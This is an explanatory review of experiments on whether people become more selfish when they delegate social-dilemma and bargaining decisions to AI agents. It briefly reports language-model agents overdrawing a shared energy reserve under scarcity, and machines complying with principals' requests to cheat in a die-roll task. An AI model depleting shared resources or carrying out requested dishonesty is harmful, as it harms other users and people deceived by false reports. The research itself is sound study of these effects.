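# Does delegating social dilemma decisions to AI agents make people more selfish?

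## What does it mean to delegate a social dilemma, and how is selfishness measured?

A social dilemma is a situation in which each person gains by choosing selfishly, but everyone is worse off if they all do. Sharing a fishing ground or a pasture and maintaining a common stairwell are examples. People now delegate some of these choices to software that they select, program, train or prompt, and researchers in economics, psychology and computer science have begun to test whether doing so changes how people behave. Their results conflict, and *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) still lists it as an open question whether delegation to AI raises or lowers people's propensity to cooperate.

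*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an apartment building whose tenants share solar panels and a battery. Each tenant has an AI system that must meet its user's needs without draining the battery. A tenant whose system draws freely gets all the power it takes, but the whole building suffers if the battery runs out. The tenant is the principal, the person for whom a machine decides and who receives the payoff. The AI system is the delegate, the machine that makes the decision, and it can be anything from a simple rule to a trained model or an agent built on a language model. To find out what delegation changes, researchers compare it with direct play, in which people make the decision themselves.

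Such delegates already work outside the laboratory. Agents from the company Pactum negotiate with human vendors for Walmart, according to *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*. Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2026), in *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets*, give a numerical example of the conflict in household electricity use. Two households each want to run a 5-kilowatt appliance for ten hours, and both prefer the same starting time. Power costs more once their combined demand passes 5 kilowatts, so if both start then, each pays $500. If one of them moves to the other half of the day, each pays only $250 for energy, but the household that moved also suffers inconvenience worth $300. The total falls from $1,000 to $800, but the household that moved is $50 worse off than if it had stayed put, so neither will move on its own account. If they took turns moving,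 they would average $400 each.

Language models that share a resource do not reliably preserve it. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of the same model draw on a shared energy reserve. They told each copy to maintain its own electricity supply, gave it no instruction to preserve the reserve, and allowed no communication. The models maintained the reserve when it could replenish itself as fast as the group needed power. Under scarcity they overdrew it, and at the harsher of two scarcity levels their early requests averaged 1.21 times the maximum the reserve could regain in a round. But the researchers wrote the instructions, so the study doesn't show whether ordinary people become more selfish when they delegate. Testing that requires human principals, a game with known payoffs and a baseline for comparison.

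### What the games measure

Most of the experiments use a few small games. In each, a player cooperates by choosing what is better for the group but worse for themselves, and defects by doing the opposite. *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* (Lorè and Heydari, 2024) sets out the usual notation for two players. R is the reward each gets if both cooperate, and P is the punishment each gets if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. The ranking of these four payoffs by size determines which game the players face.

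| Game | Payoffs | What pays a self-interested player |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Defect, whatever the other does |
| Snowdrift | T > R > S > P | Do the opposite of the other |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | Do the same as the other |
| Dictator game | One player divides a fixed sum; the other has no move | Keep everything |

The snowdrift game is named after two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift that neither wants to shovel. Each would rather the other did it, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a less valuable hare alone.

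A fall in cooperation therefore means different things in different games. In a stag hunt, someone may want the stag but defect because they doubt their partner will cooperate. Cooperation in a snowdrift game may be self-interested, since a player who expects their partner not to shovel does better by shoveling. The prisoner's dilemma is the clearest test of selfishness of the three because defection always gives the player a higher payoff. Even there, some people who would gladly cooperate with a cooperator defect because they expect the other player to defect.

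The dictator game removes that guesswork because the recipient makes no decision, so the dictator has no partner to predict, trust or outwit. The game therefore measures generosity rather than cooperation. Participants usually play it once and anonymously. *AVPR1A Variant Associated with Preschoolers' Lower Altruistic Behavior* explains that this also removes hopes of repayment and worries about reputation. *The effect of conversation on altruism* cites a meta-analysis of 131 studies in which dictators shared 28.35% of their money on average, with gifts clustering at nothing and at half. It also notes that giving is an imperfect measure of altruism, because some participants give what they think the experimenter wants to see and others give to feel generous.

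The distinction matters when comparing experiments. The German research centre RC Trust has run a programme on delegation by Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis that covers all four games in the table. In its first results, published in RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026), delegation increased prosocial choices in the dictator game but reduced cooperation in the other three, so an average over the four games would hide both effects.

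Shared batteries involve more than two people, and for groups the standard tool is the public goods game, in which players contribute to a common pot that the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among them. *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* and *Conducting interactive experiments online* use the same numbers. Four players each receive 20 tokens and choose how many to contribute. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and gives each player a quarter of it, whatever that player put in. So a player earns

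20 − own contribution + 0.4 × (sum of all four contributions).

If all four players contribute everything, the pot of 80 tokens becomes 128 and each earns 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, the pot of 60 becomes 96 and each player receives 24 from it. The three contributors end with 24, while the fourth player also keeps their own 20 and ends with 44. That player is a free rider, someone who benefits from a shared good without contributing to it. A lone contributor among three free riders does worst, ending with 8 tokens while the others have 28.

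This is a dilemma because a player who contributes a token gets only 0.4 back, losing 0.6, while each of the other three gains 0.4. Each player therefore earns more by keeping the token, whatever the others do, just as with defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. Contributions can be any whole number from 0 to 20, so researchers can detect small shifts that a choice between two options would miss. Several delegation experiments use a variant called the collective-risk dilemma, in which group members risk losing everything they kept if the group misses a target.

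### How principals instruct their delegates

An experimenter also has to decide how people will instruct the machine. The five main methods differ in how much of the decision people have to specify.

The easiest way to delegate is to pick a ready-made delegate. Fernández Domingos and colleagues offered participants five, some of which contributed the same amount every round while others adjusted to the rest of the group. People can also set the delegate's rules themselves. In a second treatment of the same study, participants all filled in the same template, choosing a threshold and how much to contribute (0, 2 or 4 units) when the other members' contributions in the previous round were below, equal to or above it. They could build a delegate that contributes when others give too little, or one that contributes only when others have given a lot.

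The remaining methods are clearest in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025). Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one US cent per point that they, or their delegate, reported, so falsely reporting a six could earn up to five extra cents. Some principals set rules, stating which number the machine should report for each face of the die. Others chose training data from three sets of example reports: one accurate, one with occasional exaggeration, and one in which every report was a six. A third group used a goal-setting interface, a dial with seven positions from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", and left the means to the machine. In later experiments, participants wrote a prompt, an instruction in ordinary language.

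Someone who wants a rule-based delegate to report a false six must write that lie into its rules, but a person can turn a dial toward profit without thinking about any particular lie.

That difference makes the methods hard to compare on a single scale. Köbis and colleagues classified each participant's choice as honesty, partial cheating or full cheating. On the dial, every setting between the two ends counted as partial cheating, whether it was one notch from accuracy or one notch from maximum profit. The main findings held when the researchers repeated the analysis with the reported numbers. A more basic limitation is that the die-roll task is not a social dilemma, because a false report takes no money from another player. The task shows how readily people will ask a machine to cheat for their gain, which is similar to selfishness in a social dilemma but not the same.

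### Four things that "more selfish" can mean

If the shared battery runs down faster after tenants install agents, there are several possible explanations. Tenants may have told their agents to take more than they would have taken themselves. Perhaps only the greedy tenants installed agents. The agents may have taken more than they were told to, or the neighbours may have stopped holding back once they knew that machines were drawing on the battery. Each explanation calls for a different remedy and requires a different comparison to test it.

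To test whether delegation makes people more selfish, an experimenter randomly assigns some people to instruct a delegate and others to play directly, keeps the game and the stakes the same, and compares the first group's instructions with the second group's choices. *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* compared people who programmed a vehicle with people who drove it themselves in this way, and found the programmers more cooperative. But people who play directly usually decide as events unfold, while people who instruct a delegate decide beforehand, so the two groups differ in timing as well as in whether they use a machine.

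The strategy method separates the effect of planning ahead from the effect of using a machine. In this procedure people state in advance what they would do in every possible situation, with no machine involved. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, *Utilizing Incentivized Economic Experiments to Test for Social Skills Acquisition* has participants state what they would do if the other player cooperated and what they would do if the other defected. If these people behave just like principals, the change comes from planning ahead rather than from the machine. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe earlier work by de Melo and co-authors that found this result. Participants behaved more fairly when they programmed an agent, and just as fairly when they only stated their choices in advance.

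How selfish people appear when they delegate to AI can also depend on whether they are compared with people acting for themselves or with people delegating to a human. In the die-roll experiments of Köbis and colleagues, people requested more cheating from machines than other participants committed when they played directly. But when people wrote instructions in ordinary language, there was no evidence that they asked machines for more cheating than they asked human agents for.

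If selfish people are more likely to delegate, delegated decisions can look greedy even when no one's behaviour has changed. To detect this effect, an experimenter has to let people choose whether to delegate and know how each person behaves without a delegate, ideally from an earlier round of direct play. Tontrup and Sprigman's *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* uses a $10 dictator game to examine whether people delegate such decisions to an AI to offload some of the responsibility. The die-roll and tax-reporting experiments of Köbis and his co-authors provide some evidence on who prefers to delegate. After both doing the task themselves and delegating it, 74% of participants said they would rather do it themselves in future, and this preference was strongest among those who had behaved honestly. If honest people are the most reluctant to delegate, the people willing to delegate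 will tend to be less honest.

Determining whether a machine acted more selfishly than its principal instructed requires a record of both the instruction and the action. Köbis and colleagues asked 390 principals to write instructions and classify what they had requested, then gave the instructions to human participants and to language models. A machine that cheats when asked to cheat fully is no more selfish than its instructions. Requests for honesty are more informative because any cheating would go beyond what the principal asked for, and both humans and machines overwhelmingly complied with those requests.

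Vague instructions make selfishness harder to judge. The models that drained the energy reserve were instructed to protect their own supply but told nothing about the reserve, so either the models or the wording could be to blame. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested users would have sustained the reserve if they valued later service nearly as much as present service. Patient self-interest therefore didn't require depleting it, and the models' behaviour looked more like impatience than faithful pursuit of the stated aim.

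Finally, other people may cooperate less because they know they face a machine, which researchers call the machine penalty. Simply comparing human and machine partners cannot isolate this effect, because the two may also play differently. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes a better design by Ishowo-Oloko and co-authors. Participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with either a human or a bot, and the experimenters told them, truthfully or falsely, which it was. Comparing participants who faced the same kind of partner under different labels isolates the effect of the label. The bots were better than humans at drawing out cooperation, but they lost this advantage when participants were told they were bots. A study of delegation would ideally add a third label, "a machine acting for a person", because the machine's payoff then goes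 to a person, and people may treat taking money from a person differently from taking it from a program.

### Required and voluntary delegation

Experimenters can require people to delegate or let them choose. Random assignment to required delegation shows how acting through a machine changes behaviour on average, including among people who would never have chosen to delegate. This is the right design for a landlord who plans to install an agent in every flat. A company that sells agents to whoever wants one needs to know what happens when delegation becomes available, which depends on both who chooses to delegate and how delegating changes their behaviour.

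Comparing people who delegate with people who don't can make delegation seem to cause selfishness even when it has no effect. Suppose 100 tenants share a battery, half of them use it sparingly and half greedily, and delegating changes nobody's behaviour. If 40 of the greedy tenants and 10 of the sparing ones delegate, only 20% of the delegators will use the battery sparingly, compared with 80% of those who decide for themselves. Researchers can avoid this error by randomly choosing who gets the option to delegate, then comparing everyone who had the option, whether or not they used it, with everyone who didn't.

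Köbis and colleagues ran their die-roll task with both required and optional delegation. In the first study, with 597 participants, those assigned to an interface had to use it. In the second, with 801, they could report the rolls themselves instead, and about half chose to delegate, whichever interface they had. The researchers then compared these volunteers with the control group, so any difference could in principle reflect who chose to delegate as well as the effect of the machine. But the share of honest choices under each interface was much the same as in the first study, so self-selection probably had little effect. It might matter more where the stakes are higher than this task's maximum of 60 cents.

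Choices about delegating can also change with experience. RC Trust describes a programme that includes direct play, required delegation and optional delegation. Its participants were more likely to delegate again when delegating had earned them more money. If selfish delegates earn more in a particular game, the people who keep using them will increasingly be those who have made money from selfish choices.

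People who decline to delegate also affect a group's outcome. Perera and colleagues modelled households that could adopt agents designed to coordinate their electricity use. Households did not lose out by adopting first, and partial adoption could still improve the overall outcome, but under some conditions households without agents gained disproportionately from the adopters' cooperation. This kind of free riding cannot occur in an experiment that makes everyone delegate.

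## When do people make their machines more cooperative than themselves?

Much of the evidence that delegating can make people less selfish comes from experiments that Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch published between 2016 and 2019. In the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019), Gratch recalled that the results surprised the team, who had thought AI representatives "might make people more selfish". They had reason to expect this, because research on human intermediaries suggests that people treat others less fairly when they act through someone else.

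Their early experiments used two bargaining games. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a share of a fixed sum to a responder, who can accept or reject it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. The impunity game has the same moves, but the proposer keeps their own share even if the responder rejects the offer and gets nothing. Both games measure how fairly people divide money and how much unfairness they will tolerate, but neither is a social dilemma.

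The impunity game is useful because it removes the proposer's fear of rejection, which may be the only reason for a generous offer in the ultimatum game. In the ultimatum game, proposers usually offer 40 to 50 percent of the sum and responders usually reject offers of around 20 percent, so even a purely selfish proposer has good reason to offer more than 20 percent.

### Fairer offers through one's own agent

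For their 2016 conference paper *Do As I Say, Not As I Do*, De Melo, Marsella and Gratch recruited 194 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Everyone played the proposer once in each game, with 20 tickets for a $30 lottery to divide. Some made their offers directly, while others programmed a computer agent by telling it what offer to make. The researchers also told some participants that they faced another person and others that they faced an agent acting for another person, but the same script answered everyone.

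People who programmed an agent offered an average of 7.09 tickets, compared with 6.33 for people who played directly. But participants offered less to other people's agents than to humans, averaging 6.29 tickets compared with 7.13.

*Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) opens with an experiment of the same design on 197 people. Its averages (7.22 tickets offered through an agent, 6.39 directly) nearly match the other paper's, and the average offer in the ultimatum game is identical to two decimal places. The two papers almost certainly describe the same data, so they count as one result. Programming an agent had a modest effect, adding 0.83 tickets out of 20 to the average offer and accounting for about 2 percent of the variation in offers that the other factors left unexplained.

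The same figures give reason to doubt that agents will make society fairer. Using an agent raised the average offer by 0.83 tickets, and facing one lowered it by 0.93. If the two effects add up, people will offer about as much when both sides use agents as when they deal with each other directly. The gain would then go mainly to people who face others' agents without using one themselves.

Fear of rejection does not seem to explain why the programmers were more generous. Participants offered much less in the impunity game, where responders had no power, but the effect of using an agent did not differ significantly between the two games. The researchers also did not find that the effect differed between cooperators and other participants. Before playing, participants completed a standard measure of how they weigh their own payoffs against other people's, which classed about 60 percent as cooperators.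 Cooperators offered 8.01 tickets and the rest 5.41, a gap more than three times as large as the effect of using an agent. With fewer than 200 people, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in how the two types respond to delegation.

The 2016 paper attributed the result partly to reputation. An agent represents its owner's values in many encounters, so the owner has a reason to make it look decent. By 2018 the researchers had dropped that explanation for their own data, because participants were anonymous and met each counterpart only once. They proposed instead that programming an agent makes people deliberate, and that people who decide before an encounter take a broader view of it and rely on general rules, including norms of fairness.

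### Turning down unfair offers

If deliberation is the cause, it should also affect the person receiving the offer. In the second experiment of the 2018 paper, 198 people played the responder and always received an unfair offer of 2 or 3 tickets out of 20. Some played directly, while others programmed an agent by marking whether it should accept each possible offer. Averaged over the two games, direct players accepted the unfair offer 62 percent of the time, while the agents accepted it 39 percent of the time.

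The programmers also reported feeling more distant from their counterparts than the direct players did. They still held out more firmly for a fair split, even though distance was expected to make people less fair. Some other effect of programming therefore outweighed any effect of the added distance.

Refusing an unfair offer is less clearly unselfish. It is unselfish in money terms, since a self-interested responder would take 2 tickets over none. In the impunity game, a responder who refuses gives up tickets only to register an objection, because the proposer's share stays the same. But refusing leaves nobody better off. In the ultimatum game, the responder loses 2 or 3 tickets and the proposer loses 17 or 18. Agents that refuse unfair offers would help the group only if proposers came to expect refusals and made better offers. The responder experiments therefore show that people who delegate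 enforce a norm of fairness more strictly, but not that they share more.

### The same effect without a machine

The third experiment in the 2018 paper is the most informative in the series because it had some people decide in advance without a machine. De Melo and colleagues repeated the responder design with 300 people and added a third group, who used the strategy method. These participants saw much the same list of possible offers as the programmers and marked which ones they would accept. Only the instructions differed, in that they asked participants to report their decisions in advance and did not mention customising an agent.

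In the 2017 conference paper *Increasing Fairness by Delegating Decisions to Autonomous Agents*, De Melo, Marsella and Gratch gave some of their 145 participants a human representative instead of a computer agent. These participants told the representative which offers to accept, again by going through the whole list.

| Responder experiment | Participants | Accepted directly | Accepted through an agent | Accepted in the extra condition | Effect size (partial η²) |
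|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 paper, second experiment | 198 | 62% | 39% | None | 0.088 |
| 2017 paper | 145 | 53% | 37% | 38% (human representative) | 0.052 |
| 2018 paper, third experiment | 300 | 60% | 45% | 46% (strategy method) | 0.034 |

Partial η² is the share of variation that the condition explains, after excluding the variation explained by the other factors. By convention, 0.01 is small and 0.06 is medium. The effect appeared every time, though it was smaller in the largest sample.

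People who planned ahead without any representative behaved almost exactly like people who programmed a machine, and so did people who instructed a human. The simplest explanation is that deciding in advance makes people more cooperative, whether or not they use a machine. If so, a landlord could get much the same benefit from a paper form that asks tenants to state in advance how they will use the shared battery. An agent that never made its owner think through the choices would not provide this benefit.

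The evidence for this reading is good but not conclusive. The agent and the strategy method differed by only one percentage point in the third experiment, but the margins of error allow a true difference of about ten points in either direction. That is large compared with the whole effect of planning ahead, which was only about 15 points. Using a machine could therefore still have an effect that a sample of 300 would miss.

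The control also covered only responders. De Melo and colleagues never had proposers commit to an offer in advance without an agent, so they did not directly test whether planning explains the extra generosity in their first experiment. Older research without machines suggests that it might. De Melo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of ultimatum games by Oosterbeek and co-authors, in which the strategy method was associated with both higher offers and more rejections of unfair offers.

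There is less evidence that planning ahead makes people more cooperative in true social dilemmas. De Melo and colleagues also cite an experiment by Brandts and Charness, who found no difference between the strategy method and direct play in the prisoner's dilemma or in chicken, which has the same payoff structure as the snowdrift game. Planning ahead may make people apply a fairness norm when the norm is obvious, such as when someone offers them 2 tickets out of 20. In a prisoner's dilemma, the right response to a partner who might defect is less clear, and thinking about it for longer could make a person more or less cooperative.

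### Programming a car to share

*Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019) reports five experiments on a social dilemma, with 1,225 participants in total.

In the scenario, a participant is travelling in a car that comes to a stop, and must decide whether to turn on the air conditioner. Three other people face the same decision at the same time, and none of the four can communicate. Air conditioning benefits the person in the car, but the energy it uses harms everyone's environment, so people who run it free ride on those who cooperate by keeping it off. According to Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?*, 96 Americans played ten rounds of this in the first experiment. Half made the choice in the moment, as if they were driving, and the other half programmed their autonomous vehicle beforehand.

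The programmers were significantly more likely to turn the air conditioning off. As in the bargaining games, the researchers found no sign that this difference depended on how much participants generally cared about other people's payoffs.

The researchers ran a second experiment to find out why. They concluded that programming makes the selfish short-term reward less salient, meaning that it stands out less in the person's mind, so people cooperate more. That fits the bargaining results, but it is a narrower claim than the earlier one about deliberation and norms. Pacific Standard illustrates it with a driver at a stoplight who reaches for the switch because the car is hot. Participants in the experiment were looking at a simulation on a screen, so programming weakened the temptation of a payoff, and the temptation to relieve real discomfort might be much stronger.

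In the third experiment, participants could reprogram their vehicles during the interaction, yet they still cooperated more than people who drove themselves. In the basic design, programming made people choose early and also bound them to the choice. The effect persisted when they could change their decision, which suggests that commitment isn't the whole explanation and that choosing early itself increases cooperation. This may be because people stick to a program they have already written unless they have a reason to change it.

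Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* reports that participants in the fourth experiment adjusted their programs to how the other players behaved. Programming still raised cooperation, whether the others behaved cooperatively or competitively. But people who start with a generous program may make it less generous if they keep losing out to neighbours who run their air conditioning at full blast.

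The fifth experiment presented the dilemma in an abstract form, without cars. This was because thinking in advance about air conditioning and the environment may remind people that they ought to save energy. Programmers also cooperated more in the abstract version, so the earlier results are unlikely to have come only from environmental guilt or ideas about how one ought to drive.

Because the game is repeated, the extra cooperation could also come from far-sighted self-interest, without any increase in concern for others. Over ten rounds, a self-interested player may hold back in the hope that the others will do the same. Someone who writes a program considers the whole series, while someone who decides at each stop may see only the next payoff. The motive hardly matters to the people sharing the resource as long as the encounters continue, but it would matter in a single encounter between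 strangers. The bargaining experiments, in which nobody met the same counterpart twice, are better evidence that the effect can survive in single encounters, but they measured fairness, not cooperation.

A later study, *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation*, also used the vehicle design and found that participants who programmed an autonomous vehicle in advance cooperated more than those who interacted directly. This adds some confidence in the basic comparison. As in the 2019 study, the vehicle carried out a setting its owner had chosen.

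### Teaching a machine by example

In the last experiment of their 2018 paper, de Melo and colleagues told participants that an agent would learn from them, instead of having them program fixed responses. The 96 participants each played the seller of a batch of mobile phones and negotiated price, warranty and financing. The best possible deal was worth 760 points. The buyer, in fact a script, opened with an offer worth 30 points and never offered much more than a fifth of the maximum.

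Some participants negotiated directly. The others taught an agent by responding to 21 example offers, three for each of seven rounds, and the researchers told them that machine learning would extend these answers to any situation. Of those who taught an agent, 23 percent reached a deal, compared with 44 percent of those who negotiated for themselves. Those who taught an agent also made higher final demands, averaging 484 points compared with 307. Points became lottery tickets only if the two sides agreed, so most people with agents got no tickets.

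De Melo and colleagues interpret this as greater concern for fairness, because the sellers were refusing to give in to an unfair buyer. Greed would explain the behaviour equally well. A seller who wants as much as possible also makes high demands, and participants could not work out an even split because they did not know what the deal was worth to the buyer. The same ambiguity appears in how the researchers use an earlier experiment by Grosz and co-authors, in which people programmed agents to be more demanding. They cite it first as evidence that delegation can reduce fairness and later as support for the prediction that this negotiation was meant to confirm.

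The teaching procedure may also have raised people's demands by itself. In a third of the examples the buyer made large concessions, and in another third moderate ones. Sellers who negotiated directly saw only the stingy offers. Sellers who did the teaching had just answered 14 better offers, so they had more reason to think a better deal was possible and to hold out for it.

In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool had participants play the responder in an ultimatum game and told some of them that their choices would train an AI to make proposals. Across five experiments, those training the AI rejected more unfair offers, giving up money to teach it to be fair. They did so even when they would not benefit from the training. When they played again later, knowing that their choices would no longer train an AI, they still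 rejected unfair offers more often than people who had never trained it.

The AI in that work is not quite a delegate, because it learns to make offers to people and its trainer is one of the recipients, who benefit from fairness. Teaching an agent to be fair when it will bargain on the trainer's behalf is a harder test, since every concession reduces the trainer's own payoff. But the result does show that people use training to set a standard. A developer who records someone's choices in order to copy them may therefore capture a stricter standard than that person follows when no AI is learning from them.

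### Simple machines and small stakes

All the agents in the bargaining experiments did exactly what their owners specified. De Melo and colleagues chose this design deliberately and left the study of agents with more freedom to later work. An owner who wanted an unfair outcome had to spell it out, as with the rule-based delegates in the die-roll task. If having to spell it out is what makes people fairer, a language model that accepts vague requests may remove the effect. None of these experiments can show whether this happens, because they predate the use of language models as everyday agents.

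The stakes were also low. Participants in the bargaining studies received $2 and a chance at a $30 prize, so acting on principle meant risking only a few lottery tickets. The researchers argued that the size of an incentive does not usually decide whether an effect appears in games like these. That may hold for small sums but not for much larger ones, such as a household's yearly energy bill or a supplier's contract. The bargaining samples were narrow too, consisting of American Mechanical Turk workers with good approval records, more than half of them between 22 and 34 years old in every experiment. Nobody in these studies chose whether to have an agent, so the results provide little evidence about people who would buy one.

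Anonymity in the laboratory rules out reputation as an explanation for why people make their agents more cooperative than themselves. But people who send agents into real markets often do so under their own names or their company's, and might instruct them more generously for that reason.

Earlier studies comparing people with the agents they programmed had mixed results, as de Melo and colleagues described in their 2018 paper. Two studies, one of them on parking, found no difference. Elmalech, Sarne and Agmon found that programming an agent moved people closer to the self-interested choices that game theory recommends. In a game of trust and revenge, Azaria, Richardson and Rosenfeld found no change in trust and slightly more revenge. Thinking ahead seems to strengthen whichever consideration the situation brings to mind, such as fairness when a bargaining offer is glaringly unfair. In the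 2026 RC Trust experiments, people cooperated less in a prisoner's dilemma when they delegated.

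## When do people make their machines more selfish than themselves?

The prisoner's dilemma result comes from the newest direct test of the question, which Inês Terrucha presented at a conference on social dilemmas in Shimonoseki, Japan, in June 2026. She and Nils Köbis preregistered the study, recording their plans before collecting data, and designed it for 3,200 participants. Depending on the kind of delegate, participants set rules, state goals, select training data or write prompts for a language model.

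RC Trust describes the participants as keeping full control over how their delegates act, but people who write rules have more control than people who state goals. In the die-roll task, Köbis and colleagues found far more cheating when people set goals than when they set rules, so an average fall in cooperation across all delegates could come mostly from one type. So far RC Trust has published only a short summary of the first results, which gives the direction of the changes but not their size, and does not separate the results by type of delegate.

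Although delegating made dictators more generous, cooperation fell in the other three games. This may be because people trusted their partners less, rather than because they cared less about them. In a stag hunt, for example, two players might get 5 points each if they hunt the stag together, while a player who hunts it alone gets 0. A player who hunts a hare gets 3 points if the other hunts the stag and 2 if both hunt hares. A self-interested player should hunt the stag only if they think their partner is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. If that estimate falls from 55 to 45 percent, they will switch to the hare without having become more selfish.

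But cooperation also fell in the snowdrift game, where the same loss of confidence should make a self-interested player more cooperative. A dislike of being taken advantage of would fit all four results better. In the three games where both players make a choice, only a cooperator can end up with less than their partner. A dictator can be generous without risking being taken advantage of. This is only a conjecture, and testing it would require asking participants what they expected their partners to do.

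The increase in giving may not last once people can choose whether to delegate, since participants were more likely to delegate again when it had been profitable. Dictators whose delegates give more away earn less, so they have a reason to stop delegating.

### Giving less with ChatGPT in between

Tontrup and Sprigman found that people who used an AI in a dictator game gave significantly less money than those who did not. Participants divided $10 with a recipient and could involve ChatGPT in the transaction if they accepted a much longer session. About 35 percent did so. ChatGPT only carried out the transfer, by giving the recipient a code needed for payment, and did not influence the amount.

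Any intermediary might make people less generous by putting distance between them and the recipient. To rule this out, Tontrup and Sprigman ran a control condition in which an ordinary computer program did the same job as ChatGPT by the same steps. The program created as much distance and had no more influence over the amount, so a difference between the two conditions would point to how people see ChatGPT. The researchers propose that people treat it as able to bear some of the responsibility.

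Participants chose whether to involve ChatGPT, and those with a prosocial outlook, who would normally give more, were significantly more likely to do so. Tontrup and Sprigman still found that users gave less than non-users, which does not fit the simplest self-selection explanation, that the stingiest people chose ChatGPT most often. Suppose that half the participants are prosocial and give $4, the other half give $1, and ChatGPT changes nobody's behaviour. If 45 percent of the prosocial half and 25 percent of the others use it, total use is 35 percent, as in the experiment, and users give $2.93 on average while non-users give $2.27. This kind of self-selection would raise users' average giving, so it would have hidden part of the effect.

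A subtler kind of self-selection could still explain the result. A normally generous person who has already decided to keep $9 may involve ChatGPT to feel better about it. The AI would then ease their conscience without reducing what the recipient gets. Comparing everyone offered ChatGPT with everyone offered the plain program would rule this out, but it would need a large sample. If involving ChatGPT made users give $1 less, the average amount given across the whole group would fall by only 35 cents.

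The conflict with RC Trust's dictator game may come from what people delegated. Terrucha and Köbis had participants tell a delegate how to act, and bargaining experiments by de Melo and colleagues suggest that deciding in advance makes people fairer. Tontrup and Sprigman's participants chose the amount themselves and used ChatGPT only to deliver it, so they had an intermediary but didn't have to write instructions. The comparison groups also differed, because RC Trust compared delegation with direct play and included people who had to delegate, whereas everyone who used ChatGPT had volunteered. An experiment that varied both the AI's job and whether people had to use it could show which difference matters.

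People may be more willing to delegate a moral decision to an AI than to another person. Hüholt and Szech (2026) gave participants a real donation choice based on the trolley problem, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Participants delegated the choice to an AI more often than to a human, whether the researchers framed the choice positively or negatively. This finding doesn't show whether people become more selfish when they delegate.

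Sharing responsibility with other people can have a similar effect. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) trained an algorithm on participants' choices and varied how much each person's choices counted. Participants made selfish choices more often when the training data came from more people and each person had less influence. Treiman and colleagues found that people set a stricter standard of fairness when they trained an AI, but that standard may slip when people know their choices are a tiny part of the training data.

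### Agents that keep their chips

Older evidence comes from students who wrote agents to trade for them. *The Influence of Social Dependencies on Decision-Making* (Grosz, Kraus and colleagues, 2004) introduced a game called Colored Trails. Four players each get a set of coloured chips and try to reach a goal square on a board of coloured squares. To enter a square, a player must give up a chip of the same colour, and players who lack a colour have to get it from someone else. They can agree to swap chips, but nothing forces them to send what they promised, and chips left at the end add to their score. Game theory therefore predicts that purely self-interested players will trade nothing, even though anyone missing a chip they need then can't reach the goal.

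Grosz and colleagues had 208 computer science students at Bar-Ilan University in Israel play 143 games. Students from the same population, working in teams of one or two, wrote agents for the game, and 11 of the 23 teams produced one that worked. The researchers also built their own agents with different levels of cooperativeness. The table compares groups of four people with groups of four identical agents, in games where players could not see each other's chips and only their own performance counted.

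| Players | Average score when everyone needs help | Average score when one player needs no help | Players reaching the goal, out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 161.0 | 141.6 | 2.5 and 2.4 |
| Student-designed agents | 94.7 | 70.1 | 1.2 and 1.1 |
| Researchers' agents that never gave chips | 35.6 | 71.6 | 0 and 1 |
| Researchers' highly cooperative agents | 237.0 | 223.0 | 4 and 4 |

The difference in helpfulness was clearest among players who already had every chip they needed. In that position, 81 percent of the student-designed agents did not take part in any exchange, compared with 11 percent of people. None of the agents gave chips away without getting any in return.

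The agents' design documents suggest that this selfish-looking behaviour came more from students overlooking helping than from rejecting it. They generally designed their agents to reach the goal with as many chips as possible, and an agent that already has the right chips can do so by ignoring everyone else. About half the teams had a selfish reason to help, because their scoring rule credited them with part of the other players' scores, but their agents did not differ significantly from the rest. People who played the game themselves under such a rule did become more helpful. Programmers have to anticipate the requests that players see as they arrive, and write code to deal with them.

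Lack of computing ability doesn't explain the low scores. The agents sent more messages than people did, and the researchers gave both the same tool for finding a route across the board. But writing an agent that can negotiate is hard, and fewer than half the teams managed it. Grosz and colleagues called the design experiment preliminary.

They also put single student-designed agents into groups with three highly cooperative ones. On the board where one player needed no help, the less helpful student-designed agents took advantage of their partners, averaging 198 points while the cooperative agents averaged 169. On the board where everyone needed help, the student-designed agents did worse than their partners, averaging 151 points to the cooperative agents' 193.

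Owners can also make an agent less cooperative after seeing how it performs. In *Understanding How People Design Trading Agents over Time* (Manisterski, Lin and Kraus, 2008), 32 graduate students wrote agents for a two-player trading game and could revise them between four tournaments. Each agent started with eight resources worth 10 points apiece and earned another 200 points if it ended with a particular set of three. In one version, each agent needed something from the other. If neither sent anything, each finished with 80 points, but if they traded successfully, they averaged 280. An agent that broke its promise to send resources kept the 10 points for each one and could leave its partner without the 200-point bonus.

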